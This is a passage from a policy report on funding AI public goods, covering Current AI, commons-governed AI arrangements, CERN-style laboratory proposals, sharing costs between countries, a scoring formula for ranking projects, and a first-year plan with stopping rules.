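Philanthropies can pay for work that embarrasses a government or a company, but a single donor can also withdraw. Pooling money from several donors reduces that risk. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* lists 17 funding partners and 60 supported organisations, and its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* describes a later joint pledge. If the 18 partners gave equal amounts, losing one would cut the budget by less than 6%, whereas the CVE list nearly lost its only funder. The fund is small, though. Its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* reports that it gave out €2.4 million of new money in 2025 and received 325 proposals.

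### Current AI

Current AI, a non-profit launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, combines several of these providers in one body. Its launch release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists seven core partners: the French government, Google, Salesforce and four philanthropic organisations, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations. Nine countries, including Chile, Kenya and Switzerland, are also partners. Current AI planned to fund open data, open tools and ways of holding AI systems to account.

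The founder, Martin Tisné, thought data was scarcer than computing power, because governments hold much of the most useful data and the public can't easily access it (Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*). In his statement at the launch, President Macron gave computing power as much weight as data and stressed the benefits for AI in France and Europe. Both aims are legitimate, but they would lead to different grants, and a body with this many backers has to keep choosing between them.

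| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Launch, with $400 million in commitments and a target of $2.5 billion over five years |
| May to July 2025 | Interim committee appointed, then a search for the first chief executive |
| February 2026 | Demonstration in Delhi of a pocket-sized AI device |
| June 2026 | First grants, totalling $3.2 million, to four organisations |
| July 2026 | Launch of Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot |

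The $400 million is pledged money, and neither the launch release nor The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* gives the amount Current AI has received. Anyone thinking of joining should ask for that figure first. France's €100 million is roughly a quarter of the total, so Current AI would probably survive losing its main government backer. But The Next Web still put commitments at just over $400 million in July 2026, when raising the other $2.1 billion at an even pace would have added about $600 million.

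Current AI's first grants came 16 months after its launch and amounted to 0.8% of the commitments. Some of the delay came from starting an organisation from nothing, as Current AI (2025) was still advertising for a chief executive five months in. The Masakhane African Languages Hub, which grew out of a network of African researchers, moved much faster. It opened a call in May 2026, received more than 800 applications and announced 26 awards in August (Brittle Paper, *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa*, 2026). At the maximum of $250,000 each, the awards would total $6.5 million, about twice Current AI's first round. The scheme was probably fast partly because it paired large donors (the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google's charitable arm) with a group that already knew the field.

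Current AI's products are at an early stage. It developed the pocket device, Suno Sutra, with the Indian government's language unit. The device works offline in 22 Indian languages, and its design is open for others to build on. Ten organisations assembled Alpha Chat in seven weeks from existing open components. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* reports that Current AI chose the Swiss model after an independent comparison of open models, and that EPFL doesn't run the chatbot, so the upkeep falls to Current AI and its partners. Alpha Chat is good evidence that the components fit together, but not that people will prefer it to a free commercial chatbot. User numbers at the end of the project's twelve-month sprint would give a first indication of that.

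Ayah Bdeir, the chief executive, told an interviewer that scale is "not always the measure" of success. She is right about languages with few speakers, since a dictionary for 5,000 people can be useful without ever having a million users. But the funder needs a different measure, such as the share of those 5,000 who use the dictionary.

Outsiders may also struggle to find out how to apply. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, found no open calls, grant sizes or eligibility criteria for 2026 on Current AI's site. Such listings go out of date, so this is weak evidence. Even so, a body that spends public money should publish its criteria, because otherwise applicants have to rely on personal contacts.

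### Goods that users run themselves

One of Current AI's first grants supports tools that keep Indigenous communities' data within their territory in the Amazon. This data is a club good by design. Bdeir supports this restriction because developers have trained models on missionaries' Bible translations before the people who speak the language had consented. A community that controls its own data can decide what to release and on what terms.

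*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sets out the choices for such arrangements, which it defines as shared AI resources for which a defined community makes its own rules about access, contributions and benefits. It places each one on a grid with five layers (data, computing, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) and eight functions taken from Elinor Ostrom's work on long-lived commons, such as monitoring and a cheap way to settle disputes.

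| Arrangement | How it works | Strengths | Weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data trust | People give control of their data to a trustee who must act in their interest | Clear membership and legal standing | Members may be able to leave but not to instruct the trustee |
| Data cooperative | Members own the body that pools and analyses their data | Members vote and share the gains | Hard to monitor when large, and short of computing power |
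| Federated learning | Each member trains a shared model on its own data and sends in only the updates | Data never leaves its owner | Expulsion is usually the only penalty |
| Public compute programme | A public body pools machines and allocates time | Monitoring | Users have little say in the rules |
| Open-weight collaboration | Many contributors build and release a model together | Shared decisions and good documentation | Somebody else usually owns the computers |

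Garrido-Merchán argues that rules for fisheries can apply to a dataset anybody can copy, because copying is free but checking, documenting, hosting and correcting are not. Common Voice, a collection of speech recordings, and LAION-5B, a collection of images and captions, are both open. Volunteers recorded Common Voice for public use, whereas LAION-5B drew on the web and ran into disputes over consent and harmful content. Its open licence didn't establish who should deal with those problems.

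He also argues that a commons lasts longer if it covers several layers, because a group that shares a model but depends on a company's computers can lose it. His main example is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model that an international collaboration called BigScience trained on a public supercomputer. BLOOM is good evidence that a large group can build a model together, but not that it can maintain one, because BigScience was a one-year workshop. The grid is better for finding what an arrangement lacks than for predicting how long it will survive. On survival, he cites Charles Schweik and Robert English's large study of open-source projects, which linked success to clear governance, easy ways to contribute and active maintenance.

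A ministry should consider letting users run a public good when they know one another and need it for their own work, as with a software library or a language dataset. The ministry can pay for a maintainer and let the users set the rules. This arrangement works less well for incident reporting, because the users would be developers, who have reasons not to report incidents.

### What needs a treaty

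Some people think this work needs a new international laboratory, a "CERN for AI". CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its twelve founding states signed a convention in 1953 that bars military work and requires CERN to make its results generally available. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income and have one vote each.

The proposals that use CERN's name describe quite different projects. CLAIRE, a network of European researchers founded in 2018, wanted a central facility to strengthen European AI research. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has drawn up a plan for a laboratory that would build advanced, trustworthy AI and cost tens of billions of euros. In 2023, Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested an international project devoted to safety research, with access to companies' models. Ian Hogarth, an investor who later chaired the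 British institute that became AISI, wrote the same year about moving the most dangerous work to a single secure site.

The effect on safety depends on whether the new laboratory replaces existing developers or adds to their number. In the earlier example of a race, five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, run a 60% risk of disaster. Adding a sixth team would raise the risk to 67%, while merging two of the five would lower it to 50%. If the model is even roughly right, resembling CERN is not enough to justify a laboratory that competes at the frontier. A laboratory that does only safety research avoids most of this problem.

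Most of the goods on the list need much less than a treaty.

| Task | Smallest arrangement that could do it |
| --- | --- |
| Publishing a test or dataset | One provider and an open licence |
| Sharing the cost of the CVE list | A contract between several governments |
| Testing a closed model | An agreement with its developer, or a national law |
| Buying a large computer together | An existing joint body such as EuroHPC |
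| Running a jointly owned laboratory for decades | A new international body, usually set up by treaty |
| Limiting dangerous development everywhere, with inspections | A treaty |

CERN's first accelerator started in 1957, about eight years after the physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory. International projects can take this long, so nothing on the first-year agenda should wait for a treaty, though the agenda can support early work on one, for example by paying for methods of checking compliance. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that concentrating on individual firms wastes time and money if a safety measure can't work without international coordination. They also suggest that countries with advanced AI but no part in the main rivalries could act as "safety entrepreneurs", sharing advances that a great power would keep for itself.

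### Who decides, and on whose terms

*Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, by Cominassi and Bani, separates three questions that people often confuse: who pays for public AI, who controls it and who chooses its purpose. Public money can achieve results like Spain's ALIA project, in which the Barcelona Supercomputing Center used a public machine to train open models for Spanish and the country's other official languages. But it can also fund a closed system that outsiders cannot inspect, or an open one that follows a supplier's plans. Cominassi and Bani want European voters to make these choices, starting with the French and Italian elections of 2027.

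Voters can decide how much to spend and on what, but not technical details such as which format to use for test results. Parliament could set the purpose and the budget, an independent panel could rank the candidates, and the people who use each good could decide how to run it. Communities should have a veto over data about them. Suppliers and corporate donors should be heard because they know a lot, but they shouldn't vote on contracts they might win or on tests of their own products.

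Dividing power between countries is harder. Blomquist and colleagues report that critics of climate policy object to talk of global public goods because it lets powerful states write the terms, then spreads the duties evenly over countries that contributed very unequally to the problem. According to a book they quote, the poorest tenth of the world's people have produced less than 1% of carbon dioxide emissions. Richer countries have used more than three times their share of what the atmosphere can safely absorb. In AI, a handful of countries build the most powerful models, while the rest may face safety requirements that slow their own development. Promising these other countries that safe AI will make everybody richer is a poor substitute for giving them a say in decisions, since they could miss both the early benefits and the chance to influence later rules.

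The reply is that work can begin locally or regionally and widen later, as it did in nuclear and aviation safety. This answers the complaint about evenly spread duties well, because nobody has to accept any duties before a global bargain exists. It is weaker on the complaint about who writes the terms, because the first few countries to agree on a test format will probably set the default for everyone without a vote from the rest. Local rules also allow what Blomquist and colleagues call regulatory flight, in which developers move to places with lighter rules.

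The founders of a shared good can schedule a full review of its rules after two or three years, with equal votes for countries that have joined since. They can also divide the cost according to how much each country earns from AI. Suppose ten countries run a $10 million programme, and two of them earn 80% of the group's AI revenue. If they split the cost equally, each country would pay $1 million. If they paid in proportion to revenue, the two would pay $8 million between them and the other eight would pay an average of $250,000 each. The UN climate convention includes a similar principle, "common but differentiated responsibilities", although its members have argued ever since about what each owes.

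### Ranking the candidates

Once the candidates have passed the earlier screens, a simple formula can put them in order:

score = benefit × chance of success × chance nobody else would do it ÷ cost

The third term roughly measures additionality. The score is the expected benefit per dollar, so a project that scores below 1 isn't worth its cost.

Suppose a ministry is considering a suite of safety tests and a database of weaknesses in AI models and agents. The suite would cost $4 million and bring benefits of $40 million. Its chance of success is 50%, and there is a 40% chance that nobody else would build it. The database, which would use CVE numbers where they exist, would cost $6 million and bring benefits of $30 million. Its chance of success is 90%, and there is an 80% chance that nobody else would build it.

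Test suite: 40 × 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 4 = 2

Database: 30 × 0.9 × 0.8 ÷ 6 = 3.6

The database looks clearly better, but small changes in the inputs can reverse the order.

| Change | Test suite | Database | Ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0 | 3.6 | Database |
| The suite's chance of success is 80% | 3.2 | 3.6 | Database |
| The suite's benefit is $80 million | 4.0 | 3.6 | Suite |
| The database costs $12 million | 2.0 | 1.8 | Suite |
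| The chance that nobody else would build the database is 40% | 2.0 | 1.8 | Suite |
| Nobody else plans to build either | 5.0 | 4.5 | Suite |

The suite would rank above the database if its score rose by a factor of more than 1.8, and estimates of benefit can easily be wrong by that much. Suppose only the two benefits are uncertain, and each estimate has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of two of the truth. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 27% chance that the suite is actually the better choice.

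The table is still useful because both projects score above 1 in every row, so a ministry with $10 million can fund both without knowing which is better. If it can afford only one, it should first check the inputs that are quickest to check. Finding out the true benefit could take years, but calling the ten or so organisations that might build a test suite takes a few days. If they all say they won't, the score rises from 2 to 5.

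The formula also leaves out the size of a project. A $50,000 project with a score of 6 gains $250,000 after costs, while the database gains $15.6 million despite its lower score. The formula leaves out harm too, so if a project might help attackers, evaluators need to subtract the expected damage from its benefit before ranking it. Two people should score each candidate separately, because projects at the top of a long list often rank there partly because someone overestimated them. If the two scores differ widely, comparing the estimates behind them can show which assumption to investigate.

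### The first year by quarter

The plan below assumes a ministry with $20 million, but a foundation with a tenth of that could follow the same order.

| Quarter | Work | Who does it | Spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | List about 30 candidates and screen them | Ministry staff and a panel of users | $0.5 million |
| Second | Fund the upkeep of goods that people already use | Their existing maintainers | $5 million |
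| Third | Start the database and the test suite | A security non-profit and a university team | $10 million |
| Fourth | Review | Outsiders who had no part in the choices | $0.5 million |
| Held back | Upkeep of the new goods in the second year | Whoever maintains them | $4 million |

In the first quarter, the ministry asks users what they lack, puts each candidate through the screening steps, and removes any that one firm should pay for or that would help attackers too much. It then calls other funders, ranks what is left, and publishes the list with its reasons. Other organisations can then say if they are already working on an item, which is the cheapest way to avoid paying for it twice.

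Upkeep comes next because it carries the least risk. The users already exist, and in most cases so do the people who know the work. $5 million would pay 16 maintainers $150,000 a year each for two years. Two-year contracts commit more money upfront than one-year contracts, but a maintainer who has to look for a new job after nine months won't get much done.

In the third quarter, the ministry starts two new goods, or three if one is small. The security non-profit hosts the database. The university team writes the tests, and a public institute keeps the hidden half of the questions. Developers pay to have their own models tested. The ministry releases a third of each budget at the start and the rest once outsiders have tried a first version. It agrees in writing who will maintain the good afterwards before it pays anything, since that is easier to negotiate while it still has money to offer.

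By the fourth quarter, the new projects will have been running for only a few months, which is too short a time to show benefits. The reviewers can check whether each project has delivered a first version, has a maintainer and has attracted anyone from outside. They should also compare the costs with the forecasts. If most projects cost 50% more than planned, the ministry should divide the scores in the next ranking by 1.5. The reviewers can judge the upkeep contracts more strictly, because users can tell them whether anything has improved.

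### When to stop

Projects rarely fail in an obvious way. A test suite can go on producing reports that nobody reads, and the people who chose it have an incentive to give it another year. Funders should therefore set the measures, and the consequences of missing them, before they release the money. The thresholds here are starting points for negotiation.

| Sign of failure | Measure | Stopping rule |
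| --- | --- | --- |
| No outside users | Organisations that used the good in the past three months, excluding the provider and its funders | If there are fewer than three a year after release, stop adding features. If there are still fewer than three six months later, end the grant. |
| No named maintainer | A named person with paid hours, and a deputy | If the post is empty for 60 days, freeze other spending on the project. After 120 days, move it to another host or archive it. |
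| One funder | The largest funder's share of next year's budget | If it is above 80% after two years, with no written pledge from anyone else, stop expanding and build up a year's reserve. If there is still no pledge a year later, plan a handover. |
| Capture by a supplier | The supplier's share of spending, and the time needed to switch to another | If one supplier gets over half the money and a trial switch takes more than 30 days, reopen the contract to competition before renewing it. If the provider can't run the good without that supplier a year later, end the grant. |

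The first rule suits tools and datasets, but basic research may have no users for years, so the ministry should judge it by whether other researchers can check and build on the results. When counting users, the ministry should also consider how many a good could have. If only four developers in the world could use a test, two may be enough.

Tracking the supplier's share of spending can miss capture by a supplier that charges nothing. A cloud company might donate all of a project's computing and still be able to shut the project down by withdrawing the gift. The team should therefore carry out the trial switch once a year, running the good for a week on somebody else's machines.

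A good need not shut down when its funding ends, and sometimes shutting it down would be reckless. If 400 hospitals look up weaknesses in the database, closing it overnight could do more damage than never having built it. The grant agreement should require six months' notice, a complete public copy of everything that is safe to publish, and an offer to any competent body that wants to take over. Data that would help attackers should go to a public institute instead. The $4 million held back would cover those six months if the ministry has not already spent it on upkeep, so the ministry should keep part of it in reserve until each good has a second funder.
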